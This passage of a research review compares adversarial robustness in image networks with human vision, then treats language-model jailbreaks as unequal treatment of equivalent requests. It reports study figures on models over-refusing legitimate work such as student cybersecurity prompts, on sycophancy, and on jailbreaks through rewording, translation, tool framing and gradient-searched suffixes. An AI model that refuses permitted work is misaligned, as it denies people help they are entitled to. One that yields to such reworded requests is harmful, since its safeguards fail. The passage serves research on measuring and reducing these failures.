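| Ordinary | 75.7% | 11.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial | 73.4% | 8.8% | 50.7% |
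| Ordinary, then AligNet | 77.6% | 15.2% | 40.2% |

Adversarial training is the standard defence against computed attacks, but the adversarially trained model did worse on ImageNet-A than the ordinary one, so a gain on ImageNet-A is poor evidence of a gain under attack. In the same comparison, AligNet scored 72.3% on corrupted photographs, against 36.6% for adversarial training and 34.3% for ordinary training. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the models or in how the survey measured accuracy, because AligNet raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by an average of only 1.8 points in the researchers' own before-and-after tests.

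There are also reasons to doubt that AligNet would help much against attacks. Each training triplet consists of ordinary photographs, so the loss doesn't directly train a model to treat a photograph and an altered copy as the same. The training also changes the late layers more than the early ones. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested early layers on the distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues used to fit LPIPS, agreement with people changed by less than two percentage points for every kind of distortion. DreamSim is a closer comparison because it was also tuned on human choices about which images are alike, and its agreement with those choices still fell sharply under attack.

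### The same three images in a different context

AligNet gives each image one fixed representation, but people's judgments of similarity depend on what else they are considering. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignored context picked the dog as the odd one out. When people chose with a picture of a deer as the reference, they picked the canoe, since the other two pictures both contain an animal.

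A simplified version with two features shows why a fixed space cannot give both answers. The dog has the feature "animal", the canoe has "vehicle" and the cart has both. The similarity of two images is the total weight of the features they share. If "vehicle" has weight 2 and "animal" has weight 1, the similarities match the first example, and the model rejects the dog with a probability of 67%. Swapping the weights makes it reject the canoe with the same probability. A fixed space has only one set of weights, so its answer is the same with or without the deer.

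Born and colleagues let the context image $c$ determine the weights:

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the representations of two images, and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. Using the context this way improved accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored it, and also helped models already trained with AligNet.

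Part of this gain follows from the way the researchers built the task. People in the original experiment saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into triplets of the two chosen images and one of the remaining images, which they counted as the odd one out. A model that isn't given the central image, here the deer, is therefore missing part of the question people answered. The result is good evidence that similarity depends on what people are asked to compare, but weaker evidence that a nearby picture changes how they see the other three.

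This dependence on context limits how well any fixed representation can match human similarity judgments, but it matters less for small attacks. The presence of a deer may change whether people judge a cart to be more like a dog or a canoe, but it is unlikely to make anyone see a difference between a photograph of a dog and a copy with imperceptible changes.

### Learning from brain activity

Odd-one-out choices reflect only the outcome of a person's visual processing. Brain recordings show activity in several regions at intermediate stages of that processing, so researchers can train a network to match a particular region. The network learns to name the object in each image and to represent images in a way that resembles the recorded activity.

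Shao and colleagues studied networks trained to match successive regions of the human ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognizing objects. Unlike the AligNet tests, their work included computed attacks. The later the region a network was matched to, the better it resisted attack. This pattern suggests that the content of the recordings matters, because the choice of region should make little difference if any additional training target made networks more robust. But researchers may also be able to record from some regions more reliably than others, which could contribute to the pattern.

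It is less clear what the networks learn from the recordings that makes them more robust. They come to rely on different spatial frequencies, but this shift explains little of the gain in robustness. Shao and colleagues suggest that the shift results from broader goals of the human visual system.

The near-perfect rank correlation they found between robustness and reliance on the human frequency band doesn't measure the size of the protection. It would be the same whether the best brain-trained network classified 5% or 50% of attacked images correctly. A fair comparison with adversarial training would need the same architecture, images, attack and limit on how much the attack can change each image. The 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, for example, isn't a fair benchmark for a ResNet-18 trained on 50 other categories.

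Even a small gain in robustness from training on brain recordings would provide evidence about premise 4 that adversarial training cannot. If a network becomes harder to fool after training only on clean images and the brain activity they produce, the gain cannot come from training on the attacks used to test it.

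## Does likeness to human vision bring robustness, and does robustness bring likeness?

Training on brain recordings can make a network harder to fool, but such experiments cover few networks. Other researchers have compared hundreds of existing models to see whether those that resemble people more are also more robust. But if adversarial training makes networks both robust and more human-like, the two properties will be correlated across models even if likeness does nothing to stop an attack.

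### Why middling likeness might be worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Their theory describes a representation by comparisons such as whether it places the cart closer to the dog than to the canoe. They define representational alignment as the share of these comparisons that have the same result for the model and for people.

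The theory is about learning from few examples. Alice, the teacher, sees a new object that Bob, the learner, cannot see, and she can describe it only by answering such questions. If Bob's representation reverses a share $\epsilon$ of her answers at random, each answer carries at most

$$C(\epsilon) = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, Bob needs at least 1.9 answers for each useful bit, and with $\epsilon = 0.4$ he needs about 34. At 0.5 the answers tell him nothing. Beyond that point the cost falls again, because Bob can learn to reverse everything Alice says, and at 0.9 he is back to 1.9 answers. The relation between likeness and learning should therefore be U-shaped, with the worst results in the middle.

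Sucholutsky and Griffiths found such a U when models learned new categories from a few examples, and when they classified sketches and other renditions. But the measured U may have a different cause. In the theory, the low point is where a model's answers differ from people's on half of all questions, as they would if the two representations were unrelated, whereas in the analysis it is the average alignment of the 491 models, which need not be the same place. Bob's trick could also explain the success of models to the left of the low point only if their answers were systematically opposite to people's. A simpler explanation is that some models represent images in a way that is useful but unlike people's. One family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

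Sucholutsky and Griffiths also report that human-aligned models are more robust to "natural adversarial" images. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-A for groups of five models, chosen by three measures of alignment.

| Measure of alignment | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of similarity scores | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Correlation of their ranks | 46.8% | 12.3% | 21.8% |
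| Agreement on three-image questions | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% |

These gaps are large, but each group has only five models, and more accurate models tend to do better on any set of photographs. Across all 491 models, the correlation between ImageNet-A accuracy and squared distance from average alignment was only 0.15 to 0.24 after correcting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. A straight line also fitted the ImageNet-A results better than the U-shape, which the researchers claim only for few-shot learning and renditions.

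As with AligNet, a gain on these fixed photographs does not show that a model resists computed attacks better. This limit also matters for the theory, because an alignment score is an average over sampled images. A model that agreed with people on 99.9% of questions would have a nearly perfect score, but an attacker would look for the remaining 0.1% or build an image unlike any in the sample.

### Likeness and computed attacks

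Hoak, Li and McDaniel used computed attacks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took 144 models from Brain-Score, a library that compares models with biological vision, and scored them on 105 benchmarks of three types. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks mostly measure its accuracy on distorted or unusual images. They then attacked every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average benchmark score explains.

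| Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) | Neural | Behavioural | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The engineering scores, which have least to do with likeness, predicted robustness best against the weakest attack. Against the strongest attack, none of the three averages had a statistically significant relation to robustness. Part of this decline may come from the test itself, since undefended models hardly differ in robustness if most of them fail on nearly every image. The figures also depend on which models are sampled. In an earlier version of the study, with 118 models, engineering scores explained up to 27%.

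Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. Against the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was how closely a model matched V2, an early visual area, in its responses to natural-looking textures. The best engineering predictors measured whether a model relies on shape when shape and texture conflict. But many behavioural scores correlated negatively with robustness under stronger attacks, as did many comparisons with human brain scans. Likeness to people is therefore too broad a property to have one relation to robustness. The promising benchmarks also need to be confirmed on new models, because 105 benchmarks and three attack strengths give 315 correlations, of which about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

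Hoak and colleagues found that the robust models' benchmark scores clustered tightly, while the vulnerable models' scores were scattered. They take this as a sign that specific kinds of alignment lead to robustness. But the sample included adversarially trained models, and that training could have produced both the robustness and the similar scores. The researchers also had to drop seven "VOne" models, whose first layers imitate the brain's first visual area, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. These models obscure the gradients that an attacker follows, so earlier reports may have overstated their robustness. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it removed some of the models built specifically to gain robustness by imitating the brain.

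### Attacks on robust networks change what people see

The reverse question is whether robust networks resemble people more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this by attacking networks and showing people the altered images. They used four versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in adversarial training. One had none, and the other three were trained against changes of total size 1, 3 and 10. For a photograph of a dog, they computed one change to make the network give any wrong answer and eight to make it give a specific one, such as "cat" or "crab". People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine categories.

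The changes had a total size of up to 30, a range in which random noise does not affect people's answers. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 30 moves each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255, so these changes were visible, unlike those of a typical attack. At that size, changes computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but changes computed on the network trained with a limit of 3 made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the change was designed to suggest a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on total change, had no such effect.

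The result was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing does not explain it. It also did not depend on starting with a photograph from the nine categories, since people chose the target 55% of the time when the starting image was an arbitrary photograph from the internet. The match with people was still incomplete, because changes had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second network of the same type. Raising the limit in adversarial training did not steadily increase the effect on people. Training with a limit of 1 gave weaker effects than training with a limit of 3, but a limit of 10 disrupted people's answers less than a limit of 3.

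The four networks shared an architecture and training photographs, so adversarial training probably caused the difference between them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated models. The result shows that the patterns a robust network responds to are often ones that people respond to as well.

That creates a problem for measuring robustness, as Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because at most one of four raters (three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, and no person gave it with high confidence. The human raters were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the same images before the attack, although the attack targeted only the network.

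They also estimated how far adversarial training can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss $L$ with a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that depend partly on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. With perfect synthetic images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for the team's best network.

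The team's estimate for people, 90.46%, is close to this predicted ceiling. If both are right, networks stop improving roughly where the attacked images no longer match their labels. The agreement could also be a coincidence, because the prediction extends far beyond the data and the human figure comes from images that fooled one network. Attacking a network with different weaknesses would produce different images. The figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because nobody computed an attack against the raters.

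### Where robust networks disagree

Gaziv and colleagues looked for images that would change a robust network's answer, and found that these images often changed people's answers too. Reznik and colleagues looked for controversial stimuli, images on which two robust networks give different answers, so that at least one network's answer must differ from any given person's.

1. Choose two networks and give each its own target category, such as lion for one and race car for the other.
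2. Feed 130 numbers to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Of these, 128 affect the details of the image and two set the mixture of the target categories.
3. Score the resulting image $x$ by how confidently each network chooses its target:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x)$$

4. Try 22 sets of numbers, shift the search towards those with the lowest scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.
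5. Run the search eight times and keep the three images with the strongest disagreement.

If both networks give their targets a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1, the score is 2.31, so the search cannot succeed by convincing only one network. The search needs no gradients, so obscuring a network's gradients does not protect against it. It uses a generator to help keep the images recognizable to viewers. In earlier work that changed pixels directly, images built to divide two robust networks were often unrecognizable, and a disagreement over meaningless noise is little evidence of where people place the boundary between lions and cars.

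Four adversarially trained networks form six pairs, and eight categories give 56 ordered pairs of targets. Three images for each combination of network pair and target pair make up the 1,008 stimuli. Ten of the 60 participants judged each image. They chose between the two target categories and stated how certain they were, with no time limit.

| What predicts a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
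| Each of the four networks, on images built to make it disagree with another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks, on images built from the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other participant | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine participants | 85.0–86.8% |

The figures in the top row had to average 50%, since exactly one network in each pair matches any choice, so that low average is not evidence against the networks. The same applies to the images on which all ten people agreed, where the four networks scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

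But the design did not force each network to score 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated people's choices from one network's probabilities, with about as much variation as real people show, and that network agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. So a network that responded to these images as people do would have stood out, with the others scoring lower, but none stood out. When the researchers also counted how strongly networks and people favored an answer, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive relation to people's choices.

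The other comparisons are more informative, because the design does not fix their average. Each of the four networks agreed with people well above chance on images built from the other three, so much of the original failure was specific to the networks being attacked. Feather and colleagues had found something similar with metamers, which other networks often failed to recognize. Even the best of the 17 further networks scored 73.2%, below the 81.3% for a single other participant.

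These images are still an unusually difficult sample. The search kept only images that two robust networks classified differently, and the same images are likely to be hard for other robust networks. Agreement among the 17 networks averaged only 67.2%. On ordinary photographs of lions and race cars, both networks and people would agree far more often.

The experiment supports the conclusion that a network can be robust without drawing category boundaries where people do. It does not show that robustness brings no likeness, because it included no ordinary, non-robust network for comparison. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on small images that did make this comparison. When only one of the two networks was adversarially trained, people tended to agree with that one.

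Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. With so few networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relation. But there is also a reason to expect little relation. These networks were adversarially trained to keep their answer constant only within 4 steps out of 255 per pixel value around each training photograph. The controversial stimuli lie far outside those regions, where the training does not directly constrain which category a network chooses. A robust network can therefore ignore small changes near a clear photograph, as people do, and still put the border between lion and race car in a different place than people would.

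### Robust networks and monkey brains

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with monkeys on images that were not designed to cause disagreement. They used recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a monkey's neural activity that best separates the two, and measured each picture's position along it. They did the same for each network's second-to-last layer. The positions in two systems correlate if the cars that fall closer to the planes in one system also tend to do so in the other.

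The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. Between monkeys and 43 ordinary networks it averaged 0.29, and between monkeys and nine adversarially trained networks it was 0.27. The adversarially trained networks correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.69. This suggests that adversarial training pushes networks towards a common solution that differs from the monkeys'. It also supports the other reading of the tight cluster that Hoak and colleagues found, since networks can end up alike just because they were trained in the same way.

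Qian and colleagues used data from only two monkeys, with about 100 neurons from each, and their adversarially trained networks differed from the ordinary ones in more than training. Other researchers, using other measures, have found that robust networks match the primate visual system better. Qian and colleagues' measure counts only what helps to separate two categories, so a network could match the brain better in other respects without scoring higher.

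### What changing one thing at a time adds

Training data can affect both likeness and performance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths observed that training first on a larger version of ImageNet raised both a model's alignment with human similarity judgments and its ability to learn from few examples. Their correction for ImageNet accuracy doesn't remove this influence, because two equally accurate models can have learned from different images. More data seems to have the opposite effect on the measure used in the monkey comparison, where networks trained on larger datasets averaged only 0.24, below those trained on standard ImageNet.

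Scale causes a similar problem. Making a standard ResNet deeper improved its alignment but not its few-shot learning, while making a newer version deeper improved its few-shot learning but not its alignment. A correlation across hundreds of models mixes all these influences, and choosing different models or benchmarks can change its size or even its sign.

Experiments that change one aspect of training and hold the rest fixed avoid much of this. In these experiments, making a model more robust usually also made it more like human vision. Adversarial training made a model's attacks more effective on people in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, made models' metamers easier for people to recognize, and brought CLIP's similarity scores somewhat closer to human choices.

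Results on whether likeness to human vision brings robustness depend on the kind of likeness. Harmonization increased the size of the change needed to fool a network, whereas training networks to rely on the human frequency band made them easier to fool. AligNet has shown gains on difficult photographs but not against computed attacks. Brain recordings have given the most direct support for premise 4. Besides the work with human recordings, Qian and colleagues cite an experiment in which training networks on activity from a high-level visual area in monkeys made them more robust and more like people in their behaviour.

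Even if training a network to match brain recordings makes it more robust, greater likeness to human vision may not be the cause, since an additional training target can also make the network's responses smoother for reasons unrelated to vision. Pairing the recordings with the wrong images, as Knights did with gaze maps, can distinguish between the two explanations. If the mismatched recordings gave the same protection, the gain would not depend on how the brain responds to each particular image.

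## Jailbreaks as unequal treatment of equivalent requests

Language models have the same problem with text. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and a jailbreak is a rewording or framing that makes a model grant a request it refuses when someone asks plainly. Unlike changes to a photograph, which can be invisible, the change in wording is easy to see, but the person still wants the same thing.

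Two requests are equivalent, written $x \sim x'$, if a competent person would see the same aim behind both and the same help being sought. If $r(x)$ is the model's decision to grant or refuse, equal treatment requires

$$x \sim x' \;\Rightarrow\; r(x) = r(x')$$

A model must also make the right decisions, since refusing every request would treat equivalent requests equally. It can wrongly grant a harmful request because of its wording, or wrongly refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The second error is called over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows a model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

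Refusing the balloon request is over-invariance when compared with the house request, because the model gives the same answer to two requests that people see as relevantly different. If the model would explain how to inflate a balloon, the refusal is also over-sensitivity, because only the wording has changed. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) produces such cases deliberately by having a language model make harmless requests look suspicious while still asking for the same information.

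### Four rewordings of each request

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) reworded 370 harmful requests from public test collections in four ways. They prepared the texts in advance so that every model received the same ones.

| Rewording | Method | Intent preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Machine translation into a very different language and back into English | 91.9% |
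| Translation | Machine translation into Chinese | 93.8% |
| Code-switching | An English sentence with its noun phrases translated into Chinese | 94.1% |
| Indirect framing | A language model recasts the request as an indirect or hypothetical question | 82.4% |

The last column comes from one judge, the language model Claude, so it only estimates what a competent person would say. Claude also decided whether each answer contained usable harmful help. A human annotator checked 185 of those decisions and mostly agreed, but the researchers report no such check for intent. Indirect framing sometimes turned a request into an abstract question, and answering that question does not necessarily mean the model treated equivalent requests unequally.

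No single rewording was the most dangerous for all five models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Of 20 comparisons with the plain version, one showed a statistically significant rise in harmful answers and five showed a fall. But different requests succeeded in different wordings, as the next table shows. For the table's last column, Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 requests from XSTest that are harmless but designed to resemble harmful ones.

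| Model | Harmful help, plain version | Harmful help in at least one of the five versions | Harmful requests that succeeded only when reworded | Harmless requests refused only when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
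| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four rewordings roughly halved the rate of harmful answers. But 13% of the requests got a harmful answer only when reworded, so the lower averages don't mean that rewording made the model safer for every request.

Five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the plain version five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. Changes of intent don't explain much either. Excluding rewordings that Claude judged to have lost the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

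Rewording led models both to grant some harmful requests and to refuse some harmless ones. Because the harmful and harmless requests cover different topics, the table cannot show which error rewording causes more often.

### The same request in different grammar

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed only the grammar of requests. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, all phrased as commands, and rewrote each in seven other forms, including statements and questions. They tried each harmful request ten times on 16 open models. Switching from commands to the form a model resisted least raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once by 15 to 71 percentage points.

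Gemma-2 2B, a small model, refused all the harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements. It also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms, at 25% and 30% respectively. In the other six grammatical forms, it refused 76% to 90% of the harmful requests and 8% to 17% of the harmless ones. The gap between the two rates ranged from 66 to 82 percentage points across all eight forms. Much of the effect of grammar was therefore to make the model more or less likely to refuse, whether or not the request was harmful.

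Training data may explain this. In three open collections used to train chatbots, 59% to 87% of prompts ended with a command, depending on the collection and training stage. To test whether phrasing a request as a command affects refusal, Klerings and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma's activations that is stronger for commands, and amplified it. The model then refused all 97 harmful requests that it had granted in other forms, along with roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless ones. When they amplified random patterns instead, it refused only 18% of the harmful requests. They found no such effect on everyday requests, so commands alone don't cause refusals. The model seems to combine grammatical form with signs of harm.

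### Harmless requests in alarming words

Over-refusal particularly affects people whose work requires words associated with harm. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from students defending computer networks in an official competition. Every prompt was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the others.

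Prompts with those words may also have asked for more sensitive help, so a cleaner test changes only one word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this in *Which Words a Model Fears*, using harmless requests that models had refused. Replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an uninfluential word changed it by at most 2 points. Similar replacements lowered refusal of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points. Language models, rather than people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

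In the competition data, alarming words and claims of permission together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole prompt predicted them well. This suggests that models don't simply check prompts against a list of forbidden words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that models learn to associate refusal with harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as a phrase asking for help. Refusals became less common as researchers reworded those parts to be less like the training requests.

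Defences against jailbreaks can increase over-refusal, just as defences against altered digits made networks ignore changes that people see. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports two defences that raised refusals on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 points. With either defence, models still refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, so testing on these tasks alone would have missed the problem.

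### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model may grant a reworded harmful request because its representation no longer distinguishes the request from a harmless one. Or the model may still represent the difference but not refuse. Premise 3, that models differ from people in what their representations keep and discard, fits the first explanation better.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open models responded to the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with access to tools, which are functions a model can call to do things such as search a database or change a file. The models refused 72.5% to 99.8% of the requests in conversation, but 9.6% to 79.4% when told to use the tools. Much of the drop appeared once the prompt described the tools, even when the model was told to answer in prose.

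To see whether the models still represented the harm, the researchers recorded activations just before the first word of each answer. They averaged these over harmful requests ($\mu_H$) and harmless ones ($\mu_B$), and computed the direction from one average to the other:

$$r_{\text{harm}} = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}$$

A request's position along this direction is its harm score. When applied to requests with tools, the direction from conversations scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still contained most of the information about harm, but the models refused only at higher scores. If a model refuses requests scoring above 2 in conversation and above 5 with tools, it will refuse a request that scores 4 in conversation but grant one that scores 4 with tools.

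Klerings and colleagues found a similar separation when they varied the grammar of requests. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, using only requests phrased as commands. It told harmful requests from harmless ones about 70% of the time in every grammatical form, although the rate of successful jailbreaks varied widely across forms.

Both results, like the invertible image network built by Jacobsen and colleagues, count against a strict reading of premise 3. But the harm directions with and without tools differed considerably, and partly different groups of neurons contributed to them, so the representation was affected. Activations can also contain information that researchers can find but the model doesn't use.

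The two settings are not perfectly equivalent either, because carrying out an action helps the user more than describing it. The models therefore had more reason to refuse when they had tools, but they refused less often.

Comparisons between languages must also account for misunderstanding, which can itself keep a model from helping. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked ten models for harmful help based on a web page. The models tried to fetch the page for 46.9% of requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in six other languages. Language models checked that the translations preserved the action, its target and any constraints. In one less widely used language, four commercial models fetched pages for harmless requests about as often as in English, but the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% to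 73.3%. A general tendency to use tools more in that language therefore cannot explain the rise.

The researchers also examined the answers without harmful content that four smaller models gave when they had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model blamed language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer. A low rate of harmful answers in a language may therefore reflect a model's poor command of that language rather than its safety.

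### When the framing changes the request

Some framings change the aim of a request or the help it seeks, so the right answer may change too. A novelist who asks for a scene in which a character makes poison may only want the scene to be frightening. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes harmful themes explicitly framed as fiction among prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. However, if the scene has to contain a working recipe, a reader could use the recipe. *Blind Refusal* (2026) proposes asking whether someone could take the knowledge out of the answer and use it to cause harm in a completely different context. Someone could do that with a working recipe, even inside a story, but not with a scene that is only frightening.

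By the same test, the level of detail matters. An explanation of why a poison is dangerous and instructions for making it concern the same subject but help with different things, so a model that gives the first and refuses the second is not treating equivalent requests unequally.

A user who states a profession is asking for the same help, but the claim can change how likely it is that their aim is good. If people with good and bad intentions make the claim equally often, it is not evidence of either, and the model should ignore it. If well-intentioned people make it more often, the model should refuse less. In the competition data, however, models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing these mentions lowered the refusal rate for those prompts to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned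 to associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which case some extra suspicion could be reasonable, even though every student in this data was honest.

That defence is less convincing when the effect depends on language. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 harmless requests and added a claim that the user worked for a supreme court. Refusals by Apertus, a small open model, rose from 14 to 250 in French but only from 19 to 31 in German. It is hard to see why the claim should be much stronger evidence of bad intentions in French than in German.

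It is also doubtful that a request stays equivalent when it is turned into a question. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) compared several changes to requests for help with misconduct and found that asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking the model to do it, affected refusals most. Someone who asks this may be trying to avoid misconduct, so the two requests are not equivalent. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found that a model that processes images and text refused 29.6% of statements but only 8.3% of matching questions. Affirming the content after the question raised refusals only to 19.4%, so the difference is only partly due to a question not committing the speaker to its content.

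Equivalence between requests therefore has no sharp boundary. Someone could write a series of requests, each slightly more detailed than the last, that starts with a school chemistry question and ends with a request for usable weapon instructions. As with the row of grey patches, we can reasonably demand equal treatment only for requests far from the point where the right answer changes.

### Strings without meaning

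Some jailbreaks add text that means nothing to a reader. An automated search uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes refusal less likely, much as an attack on an image finds harmful pixel changes. Rodríguez and colleagues ran short searches of this kind on seven models, using requests that the models refused both with and without tools. When the models had tools, the searches overcame 20% to 100% of refusals. Without tools, they overcame none for four models and up to 92% for the other three.

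Such strings fit the definition of unequal treatment well. A person asked what the writer wants would ignore the string, and it adds no fictional setting or profession that could change the right answer. Unlike the changes to the panda image, however, the string is visible to people, who might see it as a sign of manipulation and therefore a reason to refuse.

The explanation based on training data fits the strings less well. A model may learn to associate refusal with commands because commands are common in its training data, but a string computed for one model need not resemble anything in that data. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for images, that many small effects add up, may fit the strings better, though these experiments do not test it.

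A model can treat an irrelevant word as part of a request. Zhang and colleagues appended an unrelated word associated with harm to 130 requests that all eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. Refusals still rose when they tested one model using only cases in which it could identify the out-of-place word in a separate conversation. In a further test with harmless requests, in 98.6% of refusals the model treated the added word as part of what the person wanted. In those cases it responded to a different request from the one a person would see, so it erred in interpreting the request as well as in refusing it.

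## Training a language model to ignore what should not matter

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the plain version. If the model refuses a plain request but grants a disguised version of it, the refusal is already an example of the right response, so nobody has to write one by hand.

Researchers use this training against jailbreaks and against sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For example, a model might answer B when asked "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4", but switch to A when the user first writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model should answer B both times, because the user's preference doesn't change the sum.

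### Matching the answer or matching the activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the method. The output version, which comes from earlier work, has three steps.

1. Give the model the plain sum and record its response $y$, here "B".
2. Add the user's hint to the prompt.
3. Adjust the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded response more likely when the hint is present.

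The loss in the third step is again cross-entropy, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{hint}})$. It falls from 0.92 to 0.05 if training raises the probability of B from 40% to 95%.

The activation version compares what happens inside the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers also depend on the tokens that came before. A hint at the start of the prompt therefore changes the activations for "2 + 2", although those tokens are the same in both prompts. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

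$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{t,\,l}{\text{average}}\; \lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{hint}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}}) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights, which stay fixed. If the two lists were (1, 3) and (2, 5), the squared distance would be 1 + 4 = 5. The average covers only the final stretch of text that both prompts share.

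Before training a model this way, Irpan and colleagues tried copying activations directly. They gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt containing a wrong hint and replaced its activations with those from the plain prompt. When they replaced every layer, the model resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. This improvement is unsurprising, because replacing every layer is almost the same as deleting the hint. Replacing a single middle layer raised the figure only to 65%, which suggests that the hint's influence passes through many layers.

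The two versions also change a model differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained a Gemma 3 model on its outputs, its activations for the plain and altered prompts moved further apart, although its answers became more consistent. A model can therefore learn to treat two prompts alike without representing them more alike. This complicates premise 3, that models differ from people in how they represent inputs.

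### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

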